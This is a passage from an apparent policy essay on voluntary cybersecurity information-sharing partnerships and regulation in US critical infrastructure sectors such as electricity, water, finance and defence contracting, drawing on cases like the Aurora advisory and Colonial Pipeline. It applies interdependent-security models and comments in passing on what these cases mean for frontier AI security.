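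Electricity also combines many small utilities with some very large companies. According to Ball's (2025) testimony to Congress, its ISAC, the E-ISAC, serves more than 1,900 member and partner organisations, and its members account for over 85% of the electricity meters in North America. Most customers therefore get their power from a member utility. Dividing 1,900 by 3,300 wouldn't give a membership rate, because the 1,900 includes partners and Canadian organisations.

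However, this isn't good evidence that large firms will volunteer to pay. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the power grid, runs the E-ISAC. NERC (2024) sought in its budget filing to raise funding through statutory charges on the companies that supply electricity to customers. In Olson's terms, this is closer to coercion than to a big firm paying for everyone.

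### Water and health care

Most of the country's 50,000 or more community water systems don't belong to their ISAC, WaterISAC. Dewhirst (2026), a manager at the Virginia utility Fairfax Water and a WaterISAC board member, reports that about 680 water and wastewater systems were members in February 2026, or roughly 1% of the total. In *Research-Driven Resilience*, Corman (2026) told a House subcommittee that water had the lowest ISAC participation of any of the 16 sectors.

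The 1% figure understates WaterISAC's reach. WaterISAC (2024) estimates that its members served 231 million people in 2024, nearly 70% of the population. In an older WaterISAC count, about 400 paying members served 60%. Measured by customers served, participation is roughly 70% in water and 85% in electricity, although the two figures cover different years and areas. Water also has a core of large utilities, and most of them seem to have joined.

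That core is much less dominant than banking's. The 181 utilities in the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies serve more than 160 million people, according to AMWA's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). That is an average of about 900,000 people each, or less than 0.3% of the country. If benefits are proportional to population served, an average member would gain from paying for a sharing centre alone only if the centre's total benefits were several hundred times its cost. So the large utilities have to pool their money, which they do through WaterISAC dues that rise with the size of the utility.

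Covering 70% of the population also leaves roughly 100 million people with a non-member utility or their own well, and attackers target small towns too. In January 2024, attackers made water tanks overflow in a small Texas town, and a Russian hacktivist group claimed responsibility. A partnership that protects the biggest banks protects much of the financial system, but small towns gain little when the biggest water utilities are protected, because water systems mostly run their own equipment and don't depend on each other.

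Utilities have several reasons for not joining. Dewhirst says far too many lack the staff to understand the available security tools or the money to carry out the recommendations. They also have to replace pipes and follow water-quality rules while trying to keep bills affordable. Corman adds that 57% of water operators expect to retire within ten years. WaterISAC also has trouble reaching thousands of separate utilities. In a 2021 survey by the water industry's sector council, 55% of responding utilities called cybersecurity a high priority, but only about 25% took part in exercises that rehearse a cyberattack. Utilities that didn't respond to the survey probably do less.

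Health care has thousands of hospitals, but Corman points out that they often belong to chains with dozens of facilities under the same management, sharing systems such as electronic medical records. A chain's security team can read one warning and act on it at every facility. So, at least among hospitals, a partnership has to recruit fewer organisations than there are facilities.

Differences among members are a bigger problem in health care than in water. Water utilities vary enormously in size and equipment, but they all treat and deliver water. Health care includes hospitals, insurers, drug companies and medical device makers, and a warning about a hospital's patient records may be useless to a drug factory. Even so, Corman considers health care more mature than water on cybersecurity. It also has security regulation, mostly about keeping patient data private. Yet Corman describes the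 sector as "ravaged by ransomware", software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Water has largely avoided ransomware so far. An industry can be further ahead on cooperation and still suffer more attacks, because criminals choose their targets for other reasons.

### Is the obstacle number, dissimilarity or money?

Cost doesn't seem to explain why so few water utilities join WaterISAC. Dues start at $125 a year for systems that serve fewer than 3,300 people, which is less than many utilities would pay for a day of an engineer's time. Small systems can also join free through a partnership with the National Rural Water Association, whose state affiliates have over 31,000 utility members. If only half of those were small enough to qualify and a tenth of that half had accepted, about 1,500 would have joined, more than twice WaterISAC's total membership. In the first half of 2024,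 when WaterISAC was promoting the partnership, 94 organisations of all kinds joined.

So the fee can't be what keeps most small utilities out. They may not know about the offer, or they may have no one with time to read the alerts. It is hard to tell which from membership figures. Advertising would help if they don't know about the offer, but a lack of time calls for more staff or outside help.

Fees can still matter a great deal in other settings. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, was free for more than 20 years because the federal government subsidised it. When DHS cancelled the subsidy in 2025, the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members. By June 2026, after it had started charging, it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026), the MS-ISAC celebrates passing 5,000 members under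 the new model but doesn't mention its earlier total.

The fall in membership probably overstates how much cooperation was lost. Some of the old members used few of the free services, and some states had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived. The head of the organisation that runs the MS-ISAC said its threat information was as good as before. But nearly 500 local bodies lost access because Washington State left over a budget deficit, not because they lacked interest.

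More than half of the remaining members (2,895 of 5,618) didn't have to pay either, because fifteen states bought memberships that cover all of their localities. A town with three office staff doesn't need to weigh the costs and benefits if its state has already done so. The states act as the large member in Olson's argument, paying for small ones that would otherwise stay out. A partnership with thousands of potential members may therefore only need to persuade a few dozen organisations.

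The water sector has no equivalent payer yet. A bill before Congress would have the EPA promote WaterISAC and help utilities pay the dues, following a programme that Congress authorised for electricity in 2021. On the evidence so far, the money would bring in some utilities, but it would not give utilities the staff they lack.

The number of firms matters most at this point. If small utilities mainly need someone to explain an alert and change a password, each additional utility adds to the cost, and helping 50,000 of them would be expensive even if all of them were eager. Differences among firms seem to be the least serious of the three obstacles. Partnership in finance works despite a very mixed membership, and mixed sectors can split into smaller groups, as commercial facilities did.

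A trial now under way may help show how much price matters compared with other obstacles. In July 2026, WaterISAC (2026) and the National Rural Water Association raised the limit for free one-year membership from systems serving 3,300 people to those serving 10,000. Utilities can apply until the end of December, and the two organisations plan to study how much the new members take part. The newly eligible systems are more likely than smaller ones to have an employee who can act on a warning. If many of them join and use the alerts, the fee was a barrier for them; otherwise, even systems of this size may need more than free membership.

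## Does existing regulation help voluntary cooperation or replace it?

Finance and electricity each have thousands of firms, so a small number of participants can't explain why their partnerships have a good reputation. But both industries had government inspectors long before cybersecurity became a concern. Atkins and Lawson linked regulatory pressure to success, which leaves open whether the pressure makes firms cooperate or the rules produce the success without voluntary cooperation.

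Electricity is the best industry for seeing whether regulation helps voluntary cooperation or replaces it, because officials checked how companies responded to both a voluntary advisory and binding rules. Power companies received the advisory, about a serious weakness, in 2007, and the binding cybersecurity rules followed from 2008.

### Four ways regulation could matter

Regulation may help cooperation by introducing people to each other. A security manager who has dealt with the same agency for twenty years knows whom to call about a strange piece of software. If so, cooperation should build up slowly and continue after the rules are repealed. It should also appear wherever firms and officials know each other for other reasons.

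Rules can also set a minimum for what firms spend on security. Suppose a security measure costs a company 6, saves it 5 and saves its only rival 3, because hackers who get into one often move on to the other. A company that adopts the measure alone has to raise its prices and loses business worth 4 to the rival, so it ends up 5 worse off. If both adopt it, each gains 2. But each would gain 7 if only the other adopted it, so neither does until a rule requires both to. If rules help by setting this minimum, security practice should improve sharply when a rule takes effect, stop near the level it requires, and slip back if the rule is removed. Information sharing between firms need not increase.

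Firms may also cooperate because they expect regulation if they don't. If so, they should cooperate most while rules are being debated and less once the threat of regulation has passed.

Finally, regulation could make firms keep quiet, since few companies want to describe a break-in to an agency that can fine them. If so, regulated firms would join partnerships and read the alerts but say little about their own failures, and they would say more to a body that can't punish them.

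All four effects can occur together. Acquaintance and the threat of rules help voluntary cooperation, while a floor replaces it and silence undermines it.

### Voluntary standards with some force behind them

NERC, which now sets the grid's standards, started as a voluntary organisation after a large blackout in 1965. For about four decades nobody could fine a utility simply for ignoring its standards.

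NERC's standards weren't entirely voluntary even then. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, approves the terms on which utilities carry power, and those terms require "good utility practice". According to McClelland (2007), the head of FERC's reliability office, the commission announced that good practice included complying with NERC's standards. A utility that ignored the standards could therefore be breaking its own terms of service.

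In August 2003, four sagging power lines in Ohio touched trees and shut off, and about 50 million people lost power. Congress decided that voluntary standards could not keep the grid reliable. A 2005 law allowed FERC to make NERC's standards, including those for cybersecurity, binding and enforceable with penalties.

### The Aurora advisory

Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory carried out the Aurora test, usually dated to 2007, before any cybersecurity standard was in force. A generator has to turn in step with the grid's alternating current. The researchers showed that a hacker who took over a generator's controls could push it out of step, and the strain could wreck the machine. Repairs might take months.

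That June, the electricity industry's ISAC sent owners and operators a list of voluntary protective measures, some to be taken immediately and others within 180 days. The chairman of a later hearing gave the number of recipients as both 1,800 and 1,200, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats* (2008).

NERC then surveyed the companies, but asked only whether their plans were "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". Kelliher (2008), FERC's chairman, told Congress in *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the answers didn't show which facilities a company had protected, how it had protected them, or why it had left others alone. FERC proposed to make companies supply these details. Four trade associations and other commenters worried that the information would leak. Rather than wait, FERC asked a sample of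 utilities for voluntary interviews.

FERC staff eventually interviewed 30 utilities for six to eight hours each. Only seven had complied fully with the advisory, though Kelliher believed that the other 23 had all taken some steps. One reportedly had a ten-year schedule for measures due within 180 days. Another had never changed the factory-set user names and passwords on its control computers. In FERC's view, even full compliance didn't remove the danger, and only two of the 30 had done enough to remove it.

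FERC wanted more power from Congress, so it had a reason to stress the failures. The sample was also small, and FERC picked it for variety. But companies that agree to a day of questions are probably not the worst in the industry, so the industry's record may have been worse than the sample's.

The interviews do suggest that unwillingness was only part of the problem. Every utility asked for more technical information about the attack and how to stop it. Some didn't realise that hackers could reach their equipment, because they didn't understand how their facilities communicated with each other. At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2008), Representative Jim Langevin criticised NERC and the industry, but he also criticised DHS for providing too few technical details. A better advisory might have achieved more without any new law.

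The case fits poorly with the idea that a threat of rules makes firms act. Binding standards were already on their way in 2007, so the threat was highly credible, yet most of the utilities in the sample did only part of what NERC had asked. The coming rules even slowed some utilities, which confused the advisory with the new standards and assumed they could follow the standards' longer timetable.

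Existing relationships helped a little more. The electricity industry had worked with NERC for decades, and utilities spoke openly with FERC's staff once they were promised confidentiality. Their openness gave the government a fairly accurate picture of how little they had fixed.

### What changed with binding standards

FERC approved eight mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008. They contained more than 160 requirements on topics such as background checks, access to control systems and recovery plans. Companies had until the end of 2010 to comply with all of them.

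The industry has a lot of control over these rules, an arrangement that the article *Regulating Cybersecurity* calls "an unusual model of industry-led regulation". Industry volunteers draft the standards, and two-thirds of the industry, weighted by type of company, must vote for a standard before it goes to FERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't rewrite a standard itself.

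The first version left companies a lot of discretion. They could apply the rules using "reasonable business judgment", skip some steps if they documented their "acceptance of risk", and avoid others that would have meant replacing equipment. They also decided which of their assets were critical, and the rules covered only those. In a NERC survey in December 2008, just 31% of respondents identified even one critical asset. FERC had already ordered NERC to remove or tighten the exceptions and to have someone outside the company review the lists, but those changes took years.

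Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue in *Beyond regulatory capture* that the political process itself produces expertise, and they use the history of the grid standards as their example. On their account, engineers, security specialists and officials brought different ideas of what counts as knowledge, and had to work out together what protecting a power grid meant. They argue that calling this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has bent the rules to serve itself, misses that process, because people who talk about capture usually assume that the necessary expertise already exists and ask only whether industry or government controls it.

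If that is right, the standards are partly a form of cooperation. Companies lend their staff to write them, without pay, and learn from the other participants. But a company can also use its seat to protect itself. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 professionals about the standards. One had seen small utilities join drafting teams just to keep their own facilities out of a rule. NERC once tried to turn 25 recommendations on remote access into an emergency standard, and the industry voted all of them down.

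### One worm, two kinds of request

The best evidence on whether binding rules changed practice comes from a 2013 survey by two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Henry Waxman. They wrote to more than 150 utilities and other grid owners, and over 60% replied. NERC had recommended twelve measures against Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site. Five of the twelve were part of a mandatory standard and seven were voluntary, so the same companies faced both kinds of request about the same danger. Senator Markey's office published these results:

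| Type of owner | Met the 5 mandatory Stuxnet measures | Took most or all of the 7 voluntary ones | Took most or all voluntary Aurora measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities | 41 of 45 | 4 of 19 | 7 of 13 |
| Municipal utilities and cooperatives | 25 of 30 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Federal owners | 8 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 74 of 85 (87%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

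Companies did what the rules required and most did no more, as one would expect if rules set a minimum. The gap between required and voluntary action was widest among investor-owned utilities, which answer to shareholders, and much narrower among federal owners, though there were only a handful of those.

The true gap could be larger or smaller. Companies reported their own behaviour, and admitting a violation is riskier than admitting they skipped a voluntary measure. The mandatory measures may also have been easier or more obviously useful. But 26 fewer investor-owned utilities answered the question about voluntary measures, and those that didn't answer had probably done less. I would not read much into the exact percentages, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due only to who answered.

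Companies adopted the voluntary Aurora measures more widely than the voluntary Stuxnet ones. By then Congress had held several hearings about Aurora, and NERC had issued a new recommendation after criticism of the first, as SC Magazine reported. Companies may have had longer to act on Aurora. They may also have acted because they expected further questions.

### Do regulated companies keep quiet?

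NERC both runs the E-ISAC and enforces the standards, so a utility that tells the E-ISAC about a break-in might reasonably worry that NERC's enforcement staff will find out, especially if the attackers got in because the utility had broken a rule.

According to the E-ISAC (2026), its code of conduct keeps what members share apart from enforcement, and staff remove anything that identifies a member before passing information on, unless the member agrees. The E-ISAC still provides some information to help develop standards, and NERC has had to assure FERC that companies' confidentiality is protected when it does so, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*.

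Opinions differ on whether utilities trust this arrangement. Energy Central's *NERC's role in public-private security collaboration can deter utilities from sharing information* reports CSC 2.0's warning that NERC's involvement can discourage utilities, as well as another view that the worry is overblown. Most electricity customers already get their power from an E-ISAC member, so NERC's role as enforcer hasn't stopped companies from joining, though it could still stop them from sharing information.

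Sahin and colleagues provide some evidence that fear delays incident reporting. Eight of their 22 interviewees said that utilities hesitate to report incidents promptly because they don't trust the agencies involved. One attributed this to "the fear of what happens after that". The law requires these reports, so companies may be even more careful about what they share voluntarily.

But there were more ordinary reasons too. All 22 said that the rules don't clearly define a reportable incident, so a utility that sees thousands of attempted intrusions a day could report all of them or none. Some companies have nobody on duty at night to meet a one-hour deadline. Others see little point in reporting quickly to an agency that can't send anyone to help. A wall only removes the fear of punishment, so it probably matters less than its supporters hope. Counting utilities' voluntary reports before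 and after the standards became binding would give better evidence than interviews.

### Three industries where the rules changed

Pipelines went from voluntary guidelines to binding rules in a few weeks. Until 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) asked pipeline companies to follow security guidelines and offered to review their defences. GAO found in 2018 that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had told TSA they had no critical facilities, much as most power companies had said in 2008. TSA's pipeline security staff had also shrunk to one person in 2014, so companies had hardly anyone at the agency to build a relationship with.

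In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, with ransomware. The company shut the pipeline down for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. TSA had offered the company a voluntary security review, but it had not yet taken place. The chief executive blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move.

Later that month TSA ordered the most important pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA, name a security coordinator and compare their defences with the guidelines. A second order in July required specific protections. Operators complained that some didn't suit pipeline equipment, and in 2022 TSA rewrote the order to set goals and let companies propose how to meet them. So TSA and the companies cooperated on the details after the order had made the aim mandatory.

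The change in practice is harder to measure. Companies had to submit plans and accept inspections, which is more than most had done before. But the DHS inspector general concluded in 2023 that TSA should track compliance better. TSA has kept renewing the orders. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, but the rule was not final a year later.

In the chemical industry, by contrast, a mandatory programme lapsed and a voluntary one remains. From 2007, DHS could require plants to secure dangerous chemicals against terrorists, and by 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 sites. Congress let the legal authority expire in July 2023 and had not restored it two years later. CISA can no longer order inspections or require companies to check workers' names against the government's list of suspected terrorists. It still offers advice and visits through ChemLock, a voluntary programme it started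 in 2021.

The lapse would be an ideal test of whether good security habits outlast the rules, except that the inspections it ended were also the main source of data. According to CISA, more than a third of inspections before the lapse found at least one gap in a plant's security, which suggests that even companies under binding rules let their security slip between visits. Plants may have since kept up the guards and fences they had already paid for, but nobody can now count the gaps.

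The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association, asked Congress to bring the rules back. This suggests that companies didn't see them only as a burden, and may have valued a minimum standard that also applied to competitors. The programme also gave companies the terrorist check, which they can't do themselves.

Cybersecurity rules for water systems lasted only a few months. In March 2023 the EPA sent states a memorandum telling them to include cybersecurity in their existing inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two national water associations joined them. They argued that the EPA was imposing a new requirement without following the proper procedure, and that state inspectors lacked the necessary skills. A court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The EPA has since relied on free assessments,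 advice and the narrower powers it already had.

One of those powers comes from a 2018 law, which requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and write an emergency plan. In May 2024 the EPA reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating the law's basic requirements, and that some still used default passwords. When inspectors rarely check compliance, a legal requirement seems to achieve little more than a voluntary advisory.

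Since the memorandum's defeat, one of the two associations, the American Water Works Association, has backed a bill, first introduced in 2024, to create a body like NERC. The industry would draft binding standards and the EPA would approve them. The threat of rules apparently led to a proposal for different rules, not for voluntary cooperation. Few utilities had joined WaterISAC by 2026.

### When promises are more than symbolic

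Pollution research offers a larger body of evidence on whether firms keep voluntary promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves, and the study examined which of these then complied better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

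This finding doesn't rule out that the threat of regulation helps, because threatening to punish one factory for past violations is different from threatening a whole industry with new rules. A factory manager facing a penalty may sign a promise just to placate the regulator, without intending to keep it. An industry trying to avoid new rules has to show results for longer. The study does undermine the idea that fear alone is enough. In *Virtue or Else*, an account of the research for a general audience, Ruvinsky contrasts regulators' "watchful eyes" with their "shaking fists" and credits the watching with making firms follow through.

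Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer accidental toxic releases afterwards, and that regulators scrutinised them less. But the benefit appeared only among facilities with clean records. Regulators can therefore reasonably ease scrutiny of firms that were already behaving well, but easing it for every firm that signs up would remove what makes the promises credible.

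Applying this to cybersecurity takes some care. Regulators don't choose at random which factories to watch, so the watched ones may differ in other ways. Pollution is also easier to detect than a weak password, and every facility in the study already had to obey the Clean Air Act. An industry with few inspectors, such as frontier AI, lacks the conditions under which Short and Toffel found that self-regulation worked. Still, their results fit the electric grid well. NERC's three-option survey was barely surveillance, and only day-long interviews revealed how little companies had done.

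### The case against rules

Business groups draw a different lesson. The executives on the National Infrastructure Advisory Council preferred partnership to regulation. The Internet Security Alliance, a trade association with members from several industries, goes further, arguing that regulation takes security staff away from security work and that regulated sectors are no more secure than others.

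The complaint about wasted effort is well supported, including by people who like the standards. All of Sahin and colleagues' interviewees said preparing for an audit takes a lot of time, and one knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence. Sixteen said some utilities take people off operations and maintenance to prepare. Ten thought the effort outweighed the security benefit. Companies also hold mock audits, in which a colleague plays a hostile auditor.

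Some rules also go out of date. The standards require companies to use complex passwords and change them regularly, while many security experts now prefer long, simple phrases. Utilities have to review software updates every 35 days, and one interviewee said that separating security updates from the rest was probably the biggest "waste of time".

Yet the same 22 people all agreed that the standards give the industry a baseline of security. Seventeen considered fines essential, and twelve thought that current penalties weren't enough of a deterrent. Many of them earn their living from the standards, so their approval should count for somewhat less, as should a trade association's disapproval. Their views count more against bad audits than against rules. Most wanted easier ways to collect evidence, and longer gaps between audits for companies that do well.

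Precise rules can also save effort for firms that don't know what to do. Seven interviewees said that small utilities want detailed instructions because they lack the staff to work out their own solutions. Companies in the Aurora interviews also asked for more specific guidance.

The Alliance's other claim, that regulated sectors are no safer, is harder to test, but some examples support it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company serving 8.7 million people, was subject to federal rules on network security in 2008, and GAO still found serious weaknesses. Phone companies have had a regulator for decades, yet Chinese hackers got into several of them.

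But comparing whole sectors is a poor way to judge rules. Governments tend to regulate the industries that attackers most want to hit, and regulated firms often have to report break-ins that others can hide, so regulated sectors look worse. The label "regulated" is also too broad, since a phone company may have strict rules about prices and few about hacking. It is better to compare what the same firms do with and without a rule. The Stuxnet results favour rules on that test, at least as a way to change practice, but they don't establish that the companies suffered fewer successful attacks.

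### How voluntary are finance and electricity?

Voluntary measures account for little of the electricity industry's success in protecting its equipment. When the measures were optional, most companies did some of the work, but few finished it. The big improvement came when companies could be fined for breaking the rules. Even the E-ISAC is funded largely by charges backed by law. The Pentagon has since moved in the same direction by making security a condition of many contracts.

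Utilities' information sharing beyond the legally required reports is more voluntary, and they have an advantage in it that many industries lack. For most of NERC's history, its members were regulated monopolies that didn't compete for customers and could usually recover prudent security costs through their prices. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, argue that self-regulation of the grid was adequate under those conditions but no longer is, partly because of competition. Electricity may therefore have managed with weak minimum standards for as long as it did because utilities lost so little by spending more on security than their neighbours.

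Banks have more room to choose, but regulators are usually involved. In 2014 the council of federal bank regulators recommended that institutions of all sizes join FS-ISAC. A bank could decline, but its managers would know that examiners from the same agencies would soon ask about its security. Since 2022 banks have also had to tell their regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours. Even the eight large banks that founded their own centre in 2016 did so under some government pressure.

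Banks still decide for themselves how much to tell competitors, and no rule forced those eight to pay for shared analysis, so I think that part of finance's success counts as voluntary. But the firms that share already have security staff, minimum defences and regular inspections, largely because the government requires them. A partnership in an unregulated industry would first have to persuade firms to put all of that in place.

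## Which threats bring competing firms together?

It is easier to persuade a firm to spend money on security if a break-in would hurt the firm itself. But the firm also has to consider what other firms are doing about security, because attackers who can't get in directly may get in through a partner.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyzes firms' incentives to invest in security when their safety also depends on what other firms do. Its main example is airlines deciding whether to screen bags. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still load a bomb from a connecting flight. This happened to Pan Am flight 103, which blew up over Lockerbie in 1988. The bomb started its journey in Malta, and neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow airport inspected the bag before transferring it.

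### Two firms that depend on each other

Suppose two firms have connected networks, and a breach costs a firm 100. An unprotected firm has a 10% chance of a breach through its own systems, and protection removes that chance. An unprotected partner creates a further 30% chance of a breach, which the firm can't prevent by protecting itself. A second breach adds no cost.

If protection costs 8, each firm can expect to pay the following in losses and security spending:

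| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 8 | 38 |
| Firm doesn't protect | 10 | 37 |

If the partner protects itself, protection saves the firm 10 in expected losses, so it is worth buying at a price of 8. If the partner doesn't, protection saves only 7, less than its price, because in 30% of cases a breach would reach the firm through the partner anyway.

So either both firms protect or neither does. Each firm's cost is 8 if both protect and 37 if neither does, but a firm can't escape the worse outcome by acting alone.

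Here a firm wants to protect itself as long as it is confident that its partner will too, whereas in ordinary free riding it does best by letting others pay. A voluntary partnership suits this problem because it only has to give each firm good reason to trust the other. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could require its members to screen bags, and that members could refuse bags from any airline that didn't screen them.

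When protection is priced below 7, each firm protects itself whatever the other does. Above 10, neither does, even if it is sure the other will. At a price of 20, both would still be better off protecting themselves, since each would lose 37 if neither did, but each could save 10 by dropping out while the other paid. Trust isn't enough in that case, and the firms need some penalty. To be certain that both firms protect themselves, a regulator would need a fine of more than 13 at a price of 20, but only a little more than 1 at a price of 8. So a mild threat of regulation may be enough when firms are already close to protecting themselves.

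### What changes with more firms

With more than two firms, the value of a security measure depends a lot on how harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane. If nine of ten airlines don't screen bags, screening is worth about 7.4 to the tenth airline. That is slightly more than with a single partner that doesn't screen, because a dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular airline.

A computer virus can spread from one firm to others, even if they are protected against direct infection. Suppose each unprotected firm has a 10% chance of direct infection, every infection spreads to all the other firms, and an infected firm loses 100. Protection is then worth 10 to a firm if all the others are protected, 9 if one other is unprotected, 3.9 if nine are, and less than 0.1 if 49 are. In a large, closely connected industry, a firm therefore has almost no reason to protect itself unless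 the others do too.

The firms don't all have to buy protection at the same time. Suppose it costs 8 in the ten-firm network. Once seven firms have it, protection is worth 8.1 to each of the other three, so they buy it too. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call this tipping and give conditions for it when firms differ from each other. A core of committed firms can therefore be useful even if it doesn't pay for anything the others use.

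The model assumes that managers know the risks and that protection works perfectly. In practice, a manager may have little idea how likely a breach is or whether a partner is protected. Sharing information could help managers learn more about both.

### Who suffers the harm?

In the example, the firm bears the full cost of 100. Real threats differ in how much of the harm falls on the firm that attackers hit, on other firms in its industry and on everyone else.

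An attack that stops a firm's operations hurts it immediately. Atkins and Lawson linked this kind of threat to successful partnerships. A firm that fears a shutdown has its own reasons to want warnings, and warnings from other firms are more useful if those firms use the same equipment or face the same attackers.

An attack that destroys public trust, such as the theft of one bank's deposits, can hurt firms that the attackers never touched. Rivals then have an interest in each other's security even if they share no computer systems, much as nuclear companies did after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. This depends on customers blaming the whole industry, because rivals may gain business if customers blame only the company that failed.

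Quiet theft doesn't interrupt a firm's operations, so the firm may not notice it for years, and most of the harm may fall on soldiers, officials or customers. Suppose a breach still does 100 in total damage, but only 20 of that falls on the firm. Protection is then worth 2 to the firm if its partner also protects itself and 1.4 if it doesn't, so neither firm will pay 8 for it.

Better cooperation wouldn't help these two firms. Without protection, each expects to lose 7.4, which is less than 8, so they would agree to do nothing even if they could make a binding agreement. Someone else would have to pay for the protection, require it or make the firms liable for the harm.

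Security against theft can also move the crime elsewhere. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a visible burglar alarm drives burglars to neighbouring houses, whose owners then have more reason to buy alarms. By contrast, LoJack, a tracking device concealed in cars, discourages car theft in general because thieves can't tell which cars have it, and the people who buy it get less than 10% of the benefit. A company that quietly improves its ability to detect spies may likewise help its rivals more than it realises.

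### The attacks on American banks

From late 2011 to mid-2013, and most heavily from September 2012, hackers working for Iran flooded the websites of American banks with so much traffic that customers couldn't log in. This is called a denial-of-service attack, and it can do damage without any theft. US prosecutors later counted 46 target companies, most of them financial, and at least 176 days of attacks.

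The website attacks gave banks good reasons to cooperate. The hackers went from one bank to the next, so each bank could learn from those hit earlier. The banks also had less to hide than they would after a secret break-in, because customers could see which websites were down.

The industry's joint work with government became much more ambitious over the next few years. *Protecting Financial Institutions Against Cyber Threats* (Borghard, 2018) describes the Hamilton Series, thirteen exercises that banks and federal agencies held between 2014 and 2016. The exercises led to a plan for coordinating in a crisis and to Sheltered Harbor, a voluntary scheme in which banks keep encrypted copies of customers' account data in a vault so that they can restore accounts after an attack. They also led to work on keeping large payments moving during an outage. The two main US systems for such payments handle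 about $4.5 trillion a day.

Eight large banks set up FSARC in 2016. The next year, some firms reportedly began sharing data about foreign government hackers with the US military's Cyber Command in a pilot called Project Indigo.

Sheltered Harbor fits the idea that banks cooperate to protect public trust. A bank gains little from a rival's backup copies unless the rival's collapse would frighten the first bank's depositors.

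It is less clear how much of this the Iranian attacks caused. Borghard mentions them as an example of the danger but doesn't say they led to these projects. Other events may also have contributed. In February 2013, while the attacks were still going on, the president ordered DHS to identify the companies where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. In 2016, North Korean hackers stole money from Bangladesh's central bank through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. FS-ISAC was already about 13 years old when the heaviest attacks began, so the attacks probably strengthened an existing partnership. They might have achieved much less in an industry that had none.

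### The blackout in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, until engineers went to the substations and switched it back on by hand. It was the first publicly known blackout caused by hackers.

American power companies lost nothing in the attack, but they could imagine the same thing happening to them. The US government sent a team to investigate. In March 2016 the E-ISAC and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published a detailed account of the attack that utilities could compare with their own defences. That year the industry also set up a mutual assistance programme, in which utilities lend each other cybersecurity specialists in an emergency, as they had long lent repair crews after storms.

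The Ukraine blackout was one reason for this programme, but an industry exercise held a month earlier had already pointed to the need for it. The attack also led the regulator, FERC, to ask in July 2016 whether its binding rules for control centres needed to change.

The blackout in Ukraine may have persuaded utilities more than the Aurora test of 2007 did, since a real blackout is harder to dismiss than a laboratory experiment. But no interviews like FERC's after Aurora show whether utilities fixed more this time. The mutual assistance programme is evidence that they prepared to help each other, but not that they fixed the weaknesses hackers would use.

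An attack that stops operations doesn't always lead to voluntary cooperation. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the US government turned to binding orders. Banks and power companies already had bodies through which they could respond together, while pipeline companies had few ties to the Transportation Security Administration.

### Stolen weapons designs

Theft by foreign governments is a harder problem and the closest parallel to the theft of an AI company's model weights. Defence contractors have faced it for decades and seem well placed to cooperate against it. They share a major customer, the Pentagon, which badly wants to protect its designs. Many of their employees also have security clearances, so officials can show them classified intelligence. Borghard notes that the clearance system built for contractors is a poor fit for big banks, which operate worldwide and employ many foreign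 citizens.

In the late 2000s the Pentagon started a voluntary programme in which it shared threat information with a small group of contractors and they reported intrusions. In 2012 it opened the programme to all eligible contractors with clearances. In 2018 Borghard still considered it a useful model for other industries.

By then the Pentagon had stopped relying on it alone. From 2013 the department wrote security and reporting duties into contracts. Contractors that held sensitive information eventually had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and, by the end of 2017, put in place a federal standard with 110 security requirements. The companies mostly vouched for their own compliance.

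The thefts continued, and in early 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of material about undersea warfare from a Navy contractor. The Pentagon then developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which outside assessors check many of the companies that handle sensitive information. The first requirements appeared in new contracts in November 2025, and the Pentagon planned to use outside assessors more widely a year later.

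The Pentagon evidently decided that a voluntary programme wasn't enough, and then that requirements without checks weren't enough either. Yet the voluntary programme still exists, and its warnings may have prevented an unknown number of thefts from its members. Weapons designs also pass through thousands of small suppliers, and a spy can steal a design from whichever company protects it worst. One of the programme's main limits was that many of these suppliers couldn't join until 2024 because they had no clearances.

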